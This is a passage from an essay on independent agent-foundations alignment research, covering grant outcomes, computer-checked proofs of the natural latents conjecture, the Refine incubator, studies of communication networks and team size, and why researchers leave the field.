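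Leaving out the unknown cases is only fair if they resemble the others, and they may not. Sempere at first thought that grantees with nothing online had probably failed, but after following up some of the grants found that a few had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to recognise. A theorist with only unpublished partial results would be especially easy to miss. But people who succeed usually have more reason to publish.

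The results are also weak evidence about theorists in particular, because many grantees did other things and Sempere did not report the theorists separately. He kept most individual assessments private, partly to avoid hurting people who had taken a risk that failed. The two published examples are a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment, and a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow.

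The video grant was hard to evaluate even though videos, unlike theorems, have view counts. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but thought its value probably depended on whether the videos led to more researchers, more donors or some wider change in society, which was still uncertain.

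Sempere found a success rate of 30 to 40% intuitively disappointing, but thought it might be about right for a fund looking for a few big successes. That rate is lower than any of those given above for the 23 grants, and Sempere does not explain how it was calculated. People who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better. Relying on this pattern helps funders avoid failures but not find newcomers, because they will often be paying people who have already shown they can do the work without a grant.

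### How soon to ask for visible results

Funders could avoid some of this uncertainty by supporting only projects whose progress outsiders can see. In a 2023 online discussion about how to strengthen agent foundations, three researchers who took the field's value for granted disagreed about whether funders should do this. One wanted to support many small groups that build up very specialised knowledge over a long time. Such a group might solve three parts of a problem but get stuck on the fourth, and so have no answer to show. The researcher admitted that many people who claim this kind of expertise are frauds or on the wrong track.

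A reader was disappointed that the three researchers had discussed mentoring and grants but no technical problems. The reader wanted theorists to name the most important problems as specifically as possible, say which techniques had shown promise and judge whether existing theories had achieved enough to justify their complexity. As an example, the reader suggested the problem of how an AI could have a goal with limited scope. People have such goals all the time, but nobody knows how to define them precisely. The reader thought a field gets a paradigm when researchers with different viewpoints agree on which problems matter and one approach then solves many of them. The reader found it unnecessarily helpless to look instead for newcomers with completely new agendas that nobody else could evaluate. One of the three researchers agreed and said they had mainly been trying out the website's new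 dialogue feature.

Another participant wanted more people to puzzle over what agency is, without starting from a particular alignment problem. If researchers lack the right basic concepts, a list of problems will be written in the wrong ones, and everyone who works from the list will make the same mistakes. The participant cited Darwin, Faraday and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who all did open-ended work before developing their major theories. Asking for clear feedback too early would encourage projects that produce feedback but turn out to be irrelevant.

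People remember Darwin and Faraday because they succeeded, so these examples are less persuasive than they look. To know whether open-ended work is worth funding, a funder would also need to know how many equally curious people found nothing. But the participant was right that a shared list of problems can make a small field too uniform. If ten theorists work on the same three problems, they may quickly learn that those problems are hard but never find out that a fourth was more important.

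A researcher can name a problem without committing to solve it quickly. Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for the natural latents conjecture almost 16 months before Lorell's valid proof, and throughout that time outsiders could see exactly what the two were trying to prove. A theorist whose concepts are too vague for a conjecture could still describe the confusion they want to resolve and an example that a good theory would have to explain. It seems reasonable for a funder to ask for that much, but not to expect a solution within the first grant.

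Someone else in the discussion compared theorists to climate scientists, who may enter the field to reduce the harm from climate change but spend their days trying to understand the climate. Theorists should keep asking whether their research problem is useful, though not at every step. This is difficult for independent theorists because nobody else has the job of asking. One of the three researchers had seen people become absorbed in puzzles about agency without connecting them to risks from AI.

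### Neither quite mathematics nor quite science

The dispute is hard to settle partly because theorists can't simply borrow another field's standards. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) argues that the work is not really mathematics or science. Scientists look for a theory that explains their observations and test it on new ones, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that don't have to describe anything real. Altair wants to understand agents, which are real, but uses almost entirely mathematical methods and spends the working day reading mathematics books and trying to prove theorems.

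People often ask Altair what experiments the field plans to do. Altair answers that the powerful agents the field studies do not exist, that building one to experiment on would be too dangerous, and that existing models don't behave in the way the theory is meant to explain. Altair thinks researchers already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation and how learning algorithms work, but need to understand this information better to find out what those laws lead to.

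The main precedent Altair cites is computer science. Alan Turing worked out what a computer can and cannot do in 1936, probably without running experiments to resolve difficulties. People also designed general-purpose programming languages before building machines that could run them, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before there were quantum computers.

An anonymous reader replied that theorists need experiments to find out whether their mathematics describes anything that matters. The reader argued that most pure mathematics never has a practical use, and that people tend to hear about the exceptions. Computation may also be unusually easy to define, so success in defining it doesn't show that agency will be easy to define. The reader thought that humans and current AI models were obvious test cases. Both behave like agents in some ways but not in others, and a theory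 of agents ought to help answer the empirical question of which ways those are.

A second reader listed ideas that came largely from thought, including Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's account of simultaneity. This reader pointed out that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that a few very valuable successes could justify many failures. The anonymous reader answered that physicists trusted such ideas only after comparing them with observations.

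The two readers were partly arguing about different stages of research. Thought experiments can produce a good concept, as the second reader's list shows, but distinguishing it from an equally elegant bad one requires some contact with the world. Turing could think about people doing arithmetic with pencil and paper, which is very close to what his theory describes. Altair counts a lifetime of dealing with agents as similar experience. But that experience is mostly of humans and animals, and people worry about advanced AI largely because it may not resemble them.

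Another reader suggested that agents might be more like the systems biologists study, where a surprising observation often comes before the theory that explains it. For example, biologists had measured how an animal's energy use grows with its size before anyone explained the pattern mathematically. A different reader compared agent foundations to string theory, whose subject matter is also out of reach of experiments, and asked for even one testable prediction about current or near-future AI.

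Altair's claim that existing models don't show the relevant behaviour is also weaker than it was in August 2025. A year later, AI models were producing long proofs that experienced theorists had failed to find. These models may still differ from the agents Altair has in mind, but proponents of a theory of goal-directed behaviour that makes no prediction about them need to explain why it doesn't.

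When Altair and Elizabeth were discussing whether to study how chaos theory acquired its paradigm, Altair suggested that a paradigm could just be a set of methods that people generally agree solve problems. A branch of mathematics can meet this standard without experiments. For agent foundations, people would also have to agree that the solved problems relate to AI.

### What computer-checked proofs changed

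By 2026, theorists could write a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and have a small trusted program called the kernel check each step, so they no longer needed another person to check every line. Writing proofs in Lean used to take so much work that few people did it for new research, but AI models can now do most of the writing.

Miller (2026), in *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation*, describes formalization as a game in which a mathematician directs an AI system to turn an ordinary mathematical document into Lean. To win, they must produce a version that compiles, passes a further machine check and does not contain the word "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a missing proof. None of these conditions depends on the mathematician's reputation or a referee's availability.

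Lorell's proof of August 2026 is a good example of how this helps independent theorists. Lorell described it as unfit for human readers, and a year earlier a proof like that would have been nearly worthless to anyone else. Because it was in Lean, readers only had to check that the definitions and the final statement were right. One reader, who had already written their own Lean version of the conjecture without AI, connected Lorell's proof to it with a little extra code and ran the result through a stricter checker, and so did not have to trust anything the AI had written. Lean would also have rejected the faulty step that Wentworth and Lorell published in August 2025.

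The definitions still need careful reading. The same reader had seen AI models add assumptions that made a theorem easier to prove, so the proof was valid but the theorem was weaker than it should have been. People make similar mistakes. Another reader, with help from GPT-5.6, extended Lorell's theorem from two observations to any number. This reader looked over the definitions and was happy with them, but then noticed that the proof was about the wrong kind of latent.

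If someone rolls a biased die 1,000 times, any 999 of the rolls give almost the same estimate of its bias, but a single roll gives very little information about it. The bias is therefore a "weak" natural latent, which can be determined from all but any one of the observations, rather than a "strong" one, which can be determined from any single observation. With only two observations the definitions are equivalent, so nobody had needed to choose between them. The reader had meant to prove the theorem for strong latents but had proved it for weak ones. Lean accepted the proof because its logic was valid. A later proof covered both kinds.

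A correct theorem can also be too weak to use. Lorell's original constant was 1771, so if a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 17.7 bits. This guarantee adds nothing when X and Y are yes-or-no observations. A latent that reveals nothing has an error of I(X;Y), and one that copies X has an error of H(X|Y). These errors add up to H(X), which is at most one bit, so one of the two latents always has an error of half a bit or less. The improved constant of 96 gives a limit of 0.96 bits, which is still above half a bit. A constant of 2 would give a useful limit of 0.02 bits.

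Readers have since found that the constant must be at least 1.948, so its true value is between 1.948 and 96. One reader thought a proof close to the true value would reveal much more about the structure of the problem, since a proof of a loose bound can succeed for reasons that have little to do with that structure. Another asked why there was no common-sense proof. Perhaps theorists lacked an intermediate theory that would make the proof short, or perhaps the conjecture itself was unnatural. Lorell hoped a simpler proof would help explain the conjecture.

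Computer checking gives funders one less reason to distrust a theorist who has no reputation or colleagues. A grantmaker who can't follow the mathematics can rely on Lean to check the proof and ask an expert to read perhaps a page of definitions. The expert still has to judge whether those definitions describe anything a real AI does. In natural latents, as in most of agent foundations, only a handful of people know the subject well enough to try.

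## Whether independence produces more original ideas, faster

When only a handful of people can judge a theory, they can easily agree on a bad one. Having people start from different ideas is one safeguard, and it is the main argument for independent research. Supporters add that independent researchers start sooner and change direction more quickly than academics or employees. Originality and speed need separate evidence, because someone can work quickly on the same idea as everyone else.

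### Freedom from existing agendas

Researchers with no supervisor or employer can drop an inherited framing as soon as it looks wrong, which is why Wentworth thinks independence suits a preparadigmatic field so well. A student in a mature field can be fairly confident that a supervisor's problem is worth solving, but in alignment the supervisor's way of seeing the problem may be mistaken. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth considers it a very promising sign when a newcomer finds an existing strategy obviously wrong for reasons that a typical LessWrong user would miss.

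Three years later, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth was much gloomier. Wentworth had given up hope that researchers would agree on a good paradigm, and compared most of them to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, although he dropped them in the park. Wentworth tries to explain how a field could end up this way without anyone intending it, but doesn't defend the verdict itself at length.

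Suppose two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice works on how to get an AI to report what it knows when its sensors may be misleading. After a few months she realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to AI policy. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other so that a person can judge their answers. He produces some small but tangible results, feels that he is making progress and carries on, and his funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that Bob has results, but it is hard to measure whether they make advanced AI safer.

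A field can fill up with people like Bob even if newcomers choose hard problems as often as easy ones. Suppose equal numbers start on hard and easy problems every year, and 20% of those working on hard problems and 80% of those working on easy ones continue to the next year. Each group's size eventually settles at its yearly intake divided by the share who leave each year, which is 1.25 times the intake for hard problems and five times for easy ones. Four in five researchers then work on easy problems.

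Wentworth thinks AI companies add to this effect, because a chief executive who wants to win the race to build powerful AI will tend to adopt the views of whichever safety thinker they consult who thinks racing might be acceptable. Resolution has also complained that laboratories pursue too few approaches. A researcher with no employer avoids this particular filter.

Individuals also turn away from hard problems of their own accord. Wentworth imagines a third researcher, Carol, who considers the central difficulty, sees nowhere to start and goes back to something easier within seconds. She finds a justification afterwards, for example that a simpler version will still be useful. If someone argues her out of it, she finds another.

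This is a strong argument for freeing theorists from research fashions, but a weaker one for independent research as most people do it. Alice may have been independent herself. Wentworth notes that if she had kept going, her funders might have correctly seen that she had no results and stopped paying her. A theorist on six-month grants doesn't have to convince a company that the work is worthwhile, but does have to convince a funder twice a year. Only people with savings, long grants or unusually patient funders have the full freedom that Wentworth's argument requires.

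Readers disagreed about the essay when LessWrong later reviewed the posts of 2024. One thought it did more harm than good, saying that Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of people at MATS, and that much of the supposed streetlight research was a sensible choice of solvable problems. Another found the account of Carol insightful but thought that people with good research taste could do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem directly. The second reader's view is in some ways a better argument for independence, because it doesn't depend on most other researchers being wrong.

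Even Wentworth, one of the best-known independent theorists, was mainly recommending a different group of colleagues. Wentworth's remedy was to recruit people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. Wentworth had seen something like this at the ILIAD conference, where people working on the central problems wanted to talk to each other.

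### What speed saves

Independent researchers save time getting started, changing direction and publishing. Publishing on a forum is clearly faster than publishing in a journal. How much time they save getting started and changing direction depends more on the person.

A prospective doctoral student usually applies once a year and starts several months later, while Wentworth could expect a funder to answer a grant application in about a month. But preparing to apply for a grant can take months, and Wentworth received a first grant about a year after quitting a job.

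Skipping the doctorate could save several years. Wentworth has only an undergraduate degree, but says it looks a lot like a doctoral programme. After trying to train people, Wentworth concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. Independence therefore saves the most time for people who have already done that study, often at a university.

The claim that independent researchers are freer to change direction is more plausible. Bussmann, on a two-month grant, could spend a week or two on one subfield and then move to another without asking anyone. A doctoral student would normally have to persuade a supervisor first, and an employee a manager. But one supporter of doctorates in AI safety argued online that a student with a hands-off supervisor gets three to five years of almost guaranteed funding, enough to try at least two ambitious and risky agendas. Others in the discussion thought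 such supervisors were rare, especially in machine learning, and that a mathematics department might be a better place to find one.

The advantage can also disappear over a longer period. Suppose it takes six months of full-time work to find out whether a direction is hopeless. A student who spends two years of a five-year doctorate on courses, teaching and other duties has time for six attempts. An independent researcher who loses two months a year between grants, and spends a fifth of the remaining time explaining the work to funders and readers, has 40 months left out of 60, enough for between six and seven attempts. Without the gaps, there would be time for eight. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a theorist with frequent gaps in funding may explore no faster than a student.

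A laboratory job saves time in a different way, because the employee doesn't need to apply for grants and can ask a colleague about a problem the same day. The saved time helps someone whose ideas fit the laboratory's plans a lot, but it does very little for someone who wants to work on a problem outside them.

### How different independent agendas really are

Independent theorists are free to choose any problem but can still choose the same one. They mostly write on the same forum, and for years many of them applied to the same fund. They also read many of the same things. Wentworth, whose suggested reading for newcomers is all on LessWrong, warns that people who haven't read *The Sequences*, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, risk making mistakes obvious to those who have.

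As Wentworth argues, the reading helps newcomers avoid strategies that have already failed and explain their own ideas in familiar terms. But people who learn what the problem is from the same essays are likely to think of similar solutions. Wentworth quotes Adam Shimi's observation that most people who look for an untried direction end up choosing the most obvious one, which everyone else has tried.

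To avoid this, Wentworth advises newcomers to use knowledge that few others in the field have. Wentworth has drawn on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory, and suggests evolutionary biology and user interface design as other rich sources. A new idea that uses only programming, some machine learning and the blogs everyone else reads is still worth writing up, but somebody may well have had it already.

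Duplication can greatly reduce the chance that anyone succeeds. If each of k different directions succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For 30 people pursuing different directions, each with a 2% chance, it is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. If the 30 people pursue only five directions, and everyone pursuing the same direction succeeds or fails together, it is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%.

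That is the worst case, because several people are usually more likely than one to make an idea work. Suppose instead that each direction has a 10% chance of being sound, and that each person working on a sound direction has a 20% chance of making it succeed. One person still has a 2% chance (10% of 20%), but adding people to the same direction now raises the chance that it succeeds.

| How 30 people are spread | People on the same direction succeed or fail together | Each person has a separate chance if the direction is sound |
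|---|---|---|
| 30 directions, one person each | 45% | 45% |
| 10 directions, three people each | 18% | 39% |
| 5 directions, six people each | 10% | 32% |
| 1 direction, 30 people | 2% | 10% |

Even in the more favourable case, adding people to the same five directions cannot raise the chance of success above 41%, because there is a 59% chance that all five are unsound. Thirty people on 30 directions have a better chance than that. A seventh person joining a direction adds only about a quarter as much as the first did, so they would do better to start a new direction if it is at least about a quarter as promising as the existing one.

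The last condition matters because people normally try the most promising ideas first, so the 30th direction may be much worse than the fifth. Nobody knows how many distinct directions independent theorists are pursuing. The 28 people Arb Research listed in 2025 came under seven theoretical agendas, which suggests far fewer directions than people. But the number of agendas doesn't show how likely these researchers are to fail together, because two people under the same agenda may disagree about almost everything, and two under different agendas may share a mistaken assumption.

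### Refine, an incubator for new agendas

In 2022 Shimi ran Refine, a three-month incubator for alignment researchers, to address the shortage of distinct agendas. Conjecture, the alignment organisation where Shimi worked, hosted it, and the Long-Term Future Fund paid for it. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) explains the reasoning. Shimi thought that no existing approach would solve alignment alone, and that most training programmes relied on mentors who passed on their own assumptions about the problem. Newcomers who avoided those programmes could find almost nobody to comment on their work.

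Refine therefore had no specialist supervisors. Shimi was a generalist mentor who would look for value and problems in almost any approach. The first two weeks covered the history and philosophy of science and the main difficulties of alignment. In the other ten weeks, participants proposed an idea, discussed its assumptions and faults with Shimi, and then either developed it or wrote it up and started another. Refine paid them a stipend and covered their travel and housing.

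Shimi chose five people, looking first for resourcefulness, then access to unusual ideas, then an understanding of alignment. Four were from continental Europe and one was from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to it. They worked in France and then London from August to October.

Refine aimed to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. Shimi's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) reports that none of the five participants met that aim. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing an agenda, a fourth had found a neglected way to help build the field, and the fifth felt they needed to study more before working on alignment directly.

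Shimi blamed recruitment first. Refine had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and LessWrong readers, so its applicants were alike in many ways. It had no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist without looking for one. Even PIBBSS, a fellowship with a more varied group, had trouble reaching the social sciences. Shimi also wished Refine had selected more for people who could generate their own ideas, learn from their mistakes and cope with the emotional and material difficulties of independent research. The programme itself could have included more explicit exercises, started by looking for holes in existing accounts of alignment, and given a quick tour of current research.

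The results were better by other standards. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, met many researchers, and all said they would highly recommend the programme. Some established researchers thought the participants had come to understand the alignment problem deeply. One of the five, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, later helped to organise the ILIAD conference, though too late for this to be counted in November 2022. Wentworth singled out ILIAD as a place where people were making progress on hard problems.

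Shimi did not run a second round. A proper attempt at the original goal of creating new researchers would have taken more effort, and MATS and other programmes were by then training conceptual researchers well. Shimi had also come to doubt the goal, because creating new researchers leaves the hard question of how to solve alignment to somebody else, and Shimi now had a plan for working on that question directly.

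One person who had discussed the programme with Shimi thought it was too harsh to judge it only by whether it had produced new directions. They expected that even a perfectly run programme would rarely do so, and that the most common success would be a variation on an existing approach. Another person suggested asking established researchers whether the participants were well on the way to promising new directions. Both thought three months was too short.

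That none of the five participants produced a radically new agenda is also weak evidence against the format. If each had a 20% chance of producing one, which would be remarkably high, a group of five would still produce none about a third of the time. With a 2% chance each, it would produce none about 90% of the time. Shimi's observation about the applicants is more useful, because it suggests that a programme without supervisors can still attract people who learned about alignment from the same places.

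### Whether theorists should pay less attention to each other

If shared reading makes theorists think alike, they might do better by communicating less. The philosopher Kevin Zollman has studied when scientists in general benefit from communicating less. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) gives an example with four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one. Everyone knows how well the old treatment works. The researchers put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they consider better, so only the last two test the new one.

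The new treatment really is better, but by bad luck both tests go slightly against it. Each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The most optimistic researcher starts with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or about 1.94. After both results her odds are about 0.86, a probability of 0.46, so she gives up on the new treatment, as has everyone else. Work on the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one, so nobody discovers the mistake.

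If she had known only her own result, her probability would have been about 0.56, so she would have run another test and might have found the truth. The chance of both tests going wrong is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

Zollman then simulated larger groups thousands of times, with each researcher seeing either everyone's results or only those of two neighbours in a ring. The rings were more likely to settle on the better treatment, but took much longer. Zollman also tried every possible network of three to six researchers and found that, in general, those with fewer connections were more reliable but slower. In a sparse network, a run of bad luck discourages only a few people, and the others keep testing.

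Something like this may have happened in agent foundations. One commenter on Wentworth's essay thought that when MIRI gave up on its own research, many people took this to mean that any similar approach was doomed. A theorist who followed MIRI less closely might have continued. If so, independence helped by protecting people from discouraging news, though it would also make them slower to hear about a real dead end.

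The effect is much less general than it first appeared. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of parameter values. Zollman had assumed that the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time. At 52.5%, they could not detect it.

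Larger groups also had little to gain from communicating less. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the better treatment, while the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group, and hardly anyone would wait a hundred times as long to avoid an error rate of less than 1%.

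Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that sparse communication helps only when researchers are few, evidence is scarce and the options are hard to tell apart. Agent foundations seems to fit this description unusually well. But they also warned that nobody knows which real communities resemble which simulations. In their 2016 preprint, *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, they went further, calling reduced connections "a robustly poor recommendation". In the published version, they say more mildly that their results should reduce confidence that benefits from sparse communication are common in real life.

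In other simulations, researchers sometimes tried the less promising option anyway. When they did this often, the fully connected groups did better than the rings. This is probably the most useful result for funders, because it suggests that isolation helps mainly by stopping everyone from abandoning an option too early. If some people will keep exploring it regardless, the group does better when its members share what they find.

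Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, accepts that diversity has little value when problems are easy, but reports several laboratory experiments in which limiting information sometimes helped groups solve hard ones. Researchers can also preserve diversity by being stubborn or ignoring certain colleagues, but these habits slow agreement and may split a field into hostile camps. Zollman describes exploration as a public good because the explorer bears the burden of trying a doubtful option and everyone else benefits from the result. People left to themselves therefore explore too little. A grant can pay somebody to persist with an unpopular problem while they continue to read and debate other people's work.

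Zollman's researchers have a great advantage over alignment theorists because they can see whether their patients get better. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) simulates scientists who can't see directly how good their theories are. Each scientist collects data from an artificial world and fits a small neural network to it as a theory. The scientists share data and copy parts of each other's theories. They can see how well a theory fits the data they have collected, but only Louis and Dubova can see how well it describes the rest of the artificial world.

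In 2,301 simulations, the simulated scientists consistently overestimated their own theories. When they preferred to copy the theories that seemed most successful, the gap between apparent and real success grew. They discarded poor theories efficiently but explored a narrower range and missed better ones. They overestimated their theories more in more complicated worlds. When they adjusted whom they copied to maximise apparent success, their real performance fell.

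Alignment theorists are in a worryingly similar position. When deciding what to build on, they can see forum votes, grants and congratulations, but not whether a theory will apply to a future AI. Before anyone found the flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's proof, one reader had taken the proof as a sign that deeper progress was possible. Still, a neural network fitted to data is very different from a definition of agency, and the simulations don't compare independent researchers with employees. An independent researcher who needs votes and grant renewals may have more reason than a professor with a permanent job to copy whatever looks successful.

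### Small teams and disruptive papers

The best-known evidence that small groups are more original comes from Wu, Wang and Evans (2017). In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, they analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects to distinguish work that opens a new direction from work that develops an existing one. Citation counts can't do this, because both kinds of work can be popular.

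They used a measure called the disruption index, which is based on what later papers cite. Let F be the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite only its references. The index is

(F − B) / (F + B + R).

A paper's disruption index is 1 if every later paper that cites it or any of its references cites it but none of its references, and −1 if every one of them cites it together with at least one of its references. If 10 later papers cite only the paper, 4 cite both it and its references, and 6 cite only its references, the index is (10 − 4)/20, or 0.3.

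Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Lone authors were as likely as teams of five to produce a paper among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to produce one among the 5% most disruptive. Teams of ten were 50% more likely than lone authors to produce a highly cited paper, but they seldom produced a highly disruptive one. This may help to explain why lone inventors do poorly in studies that define a breakthrough by citations alone. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work.

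Small and large teams study different things, which explains some of this difference. When Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes and adjusted for subject, nearly two-thirds of the effect remained. The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines, but engineering and computing were among the exceptions, possibly because the data left out conference papers. The published version, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, covered more than 65 million works. Physics World's *Avoid large groups to be a disruptive scientist* (2019) repeated the 72% figure.

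Critics have since argued that the index mostly reflects the length of a paper's reference list. A paper with a short list might have F = 15, B = 5 and R = 30, and so score 10/50, or 0.2. Suppose it had also cited ten well-known papers, with no other changes. Some of the 15 papers counted in F would move to B because they also cite one of those ten, and R would grow because many unrelated papers cite the ten as well. The numbers might become F = 8, B = 12 and R = 380, which gives −4/400, or −0.01. Larger teams tend to cite more references, so they would score lower even if their ideas were just as original.

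Petersen and colleagues, in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), adjusted for reference lists and for changes in citation habits over time. Disruption then rose slightly with team size, but teams of two and teams of 25 differed by only 0.09 standard deviations, which the researchers regarded as noise. *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025), a reply defending the original finding, attributed this result to counting citations for only five years after publication. It found that small teams regained their advantage when citations were counted over a longer period.

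The most direct challenge so far is *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026), which uses a database of about 60 million publications. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were as long as those of single authors, then recalculated the disruption index. Small teams scored higher before the deletion and large teams scored higher after it, whether citations were counted for two years, 30 years or without limit. A short citation period is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal.

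They also proposed a new measure that compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the results. On this measure, disruption rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested how well the measure separated recognised papers, such as those that had won Nobel Prizes, from ordinary ones. If you pick one paper of each kind at random, the new measure ranks the recognised paper higher at least 94% of the time. The older index does so 26% to 79% of the time, depending on the prize or list.

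I don't think this settles the matter, because the new measure also seems to reward popularity. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100. Even if every paper that cites the reference also cites the paper, the paper scores (900 − 100)/1,000, or 0.8, against that reference. A paper with ten citations, none from papers that also cite the reference, would score only 10/110, or 0.09. Prize-winning papers are usually famous, so a measure that favours heavily cited papers would identify them well even if it did little to show whether they had opened a new direction.

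There is also a reasonable argument against adjusting for the length of reference lists at all. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) explains that this length may be part of how team size affects disruption. If small teams cite less because they build less on existing work, the adjustment also removes some of the originality that the researchers want to measure. But without it, changes in citation habits can look like differences in originality. Huang and Xie don't resolve this problem with their deletions, and they say that their results don't show what would happen if a paper gained another author.

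So it would be unwise to use the 72% figure to argue for independent alignment research, or the reversal to argue against it. The studies look at how many authors a paper has, and many people who publish alone have a salary and colleagues nearby. The studies also leave out forum posts, where independent theorists publish most of their work.

Wu and colleagues also looked at papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from several large government agencies. Small teams with this funding were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggested that reviewers might be conservative, that applicants might expect this and write safe proposals, or that teams might feel bound to a plan once it is funded. The comparison is only suggestive because it uses the same disputed index, but all three explanations could apply to a theorist who describes six months of work in advance and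 needs a renewal at the end.

Evans told UChicago News that funders should act more like venture capitalists and support many small, largely disconnected efforts, most of which would fail. The Transformative AI Fund's starting budget would cover 23 average-sized grants. If all 23 pursued different directions and each had an independent 2% chance of producing an important new idea, the chance of at least one success would be 37%. If they pursued only four directions, each with a 2% chance of succeeding as a whole, it would be 8%. Managers who score applications one at a time could easily fund the second group without noticing, since each application might look as good as those in the first.

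## Why independent researchers burn out or leave

A theorist who gives up independent research may leave alignment, take a job elsewhere in the field, or switch to another problem. These set the field back by very different amounts, although people call all of them turnover.

### What the field loses when someone moves on

Changing topic is often good for the field, because a theorist who gives up a hopeless problem has more time for a better one. Taking a job changes who funds and directs the work, but people like Demski and Gillen, who joined Resolution, still do alignment research. Only leaving alignment altogether is a clear loss to the field, and its size depends on what the person would have done if they had stayed.

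Some moves are hard to classify. Benson-Tilsen, an experienced theorist, left alignment research to work on enhancing human intelligence, but still gives the aim as reducing existential risk from AI. Others move towards technical research. *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* describes Duleba's return to technical work after running MIRI's communications team. By 2026, Duleba had left MIRI and was waiting for a decision on a grant.

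A research agenda can suffer even when the person behind it stays in the field. If the only theorist who understands an agenda takes a job on something else, the published theorems remain, but other people can't easily recover which definitions failed and why, which steps felt doubtful, and what the theorist meant to try next. When Gillen and Harwood found the flaw in the natural latents proof, Lorell was still around to help them strengthen their counterexamples. If Wentworth and Lorell had both moved on by then, Gillen and Harwood would have had to work out alone how much of the theory depended on the broken step.

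A research agenda with only one expert can end when that person leaves. Suppose everyone working on an agenda has an 80% chance of continuing each year, they decide independently, and nobody new joins. An agenda that began with one person then has a 33% chance of still having anyone after five years. The chance is 55% with two people and 70% with three. Arb Research listed only Demski under tiling agents in 2025, so that agenda depended heavily on whether one person could keep working.

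### Richard Möhn's four years

In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), Richard Möhn describes trying to become an alignment researcher from April 2016 to March 2020. He had funding for nine of those months.

Möhn began as a research student at Kagoshima University, where he experimented with interrupting programs that learn by trial and error. He also spent a lot of that year looking for a job or internship at an alignment organisation. He then worked part-time to support himself and wrote software that he hoped would persuade such organisations to hire him. A single job application took him up to a week. None of this got him a post, but the alignment researcher Paul Christiano paid for nine months of his work between January 2019 and January 2020.

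When that money ended, Möhn applied to the Long-Term Future Fund and one other fund, and both rejected him. Meanwhile, AI Safety Camp had accepted him for its 2020 programme in Toronto and picked his research proposal for one of its teams. He could not find the money to support himself during the camp, from March to May, and soon afterwards he announced that he was leaving.

He blamed nobody else and thought people had treated him well. His results had not been good enough for Christiano to continue, and he knew nobody who could have convinced the funds of his potential. Living in Kagoshima made it hard to meet such people, but he wanted to stay there for family reasons. His highest degree was a bachelor's, and he was teaching himself the basics of machine learning for the third time.

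Möhn's view of what had gone wrong kept changing. Two weeks after the post, he added that his biggest mistake was probably chasing results and jobs from the start instead of spending 2016 to 2018 studying. By December he thought doing projects might have been fine if he had stuck to one area, so that each project built on the last. He also wondered whether he should have chosen programming languages, which already interested him, over machine learning, which had seemed more relevant. He had not settled on an explanation after nine months, so outsiders should be careful about drawing a single lesson from his case.

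Möhn could have gone back to part-time work and filled the gaps in his knowledge, but he did not feel like it. He had spent four years doing what he thought he should do and now wanted to do something fun. He liked software because he could tell whether it worked, whereas he always doubted that his research was useful. He doesn't call this burnout, and it sounds more like a loss of motivation than a collapse. He still had some ties to the field, and coordinated applications for a later AI Safety Camp from October 2020 to January 2021.

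### Abram Demski after MIRI

Unlike Möhn, Demski had a long research record, well-known colleagues and readers who wanted more. Demski wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* a little over a month after the salary stopped, and still had no new funding. The discussions that ended with MIRI closing the team, and then grant applications and job hunting, had taken up much of Demski's research time in the first half of 2024. Demski decided to mostly stop worrying about money for a while, for "sanity & happiness", and get back to research.

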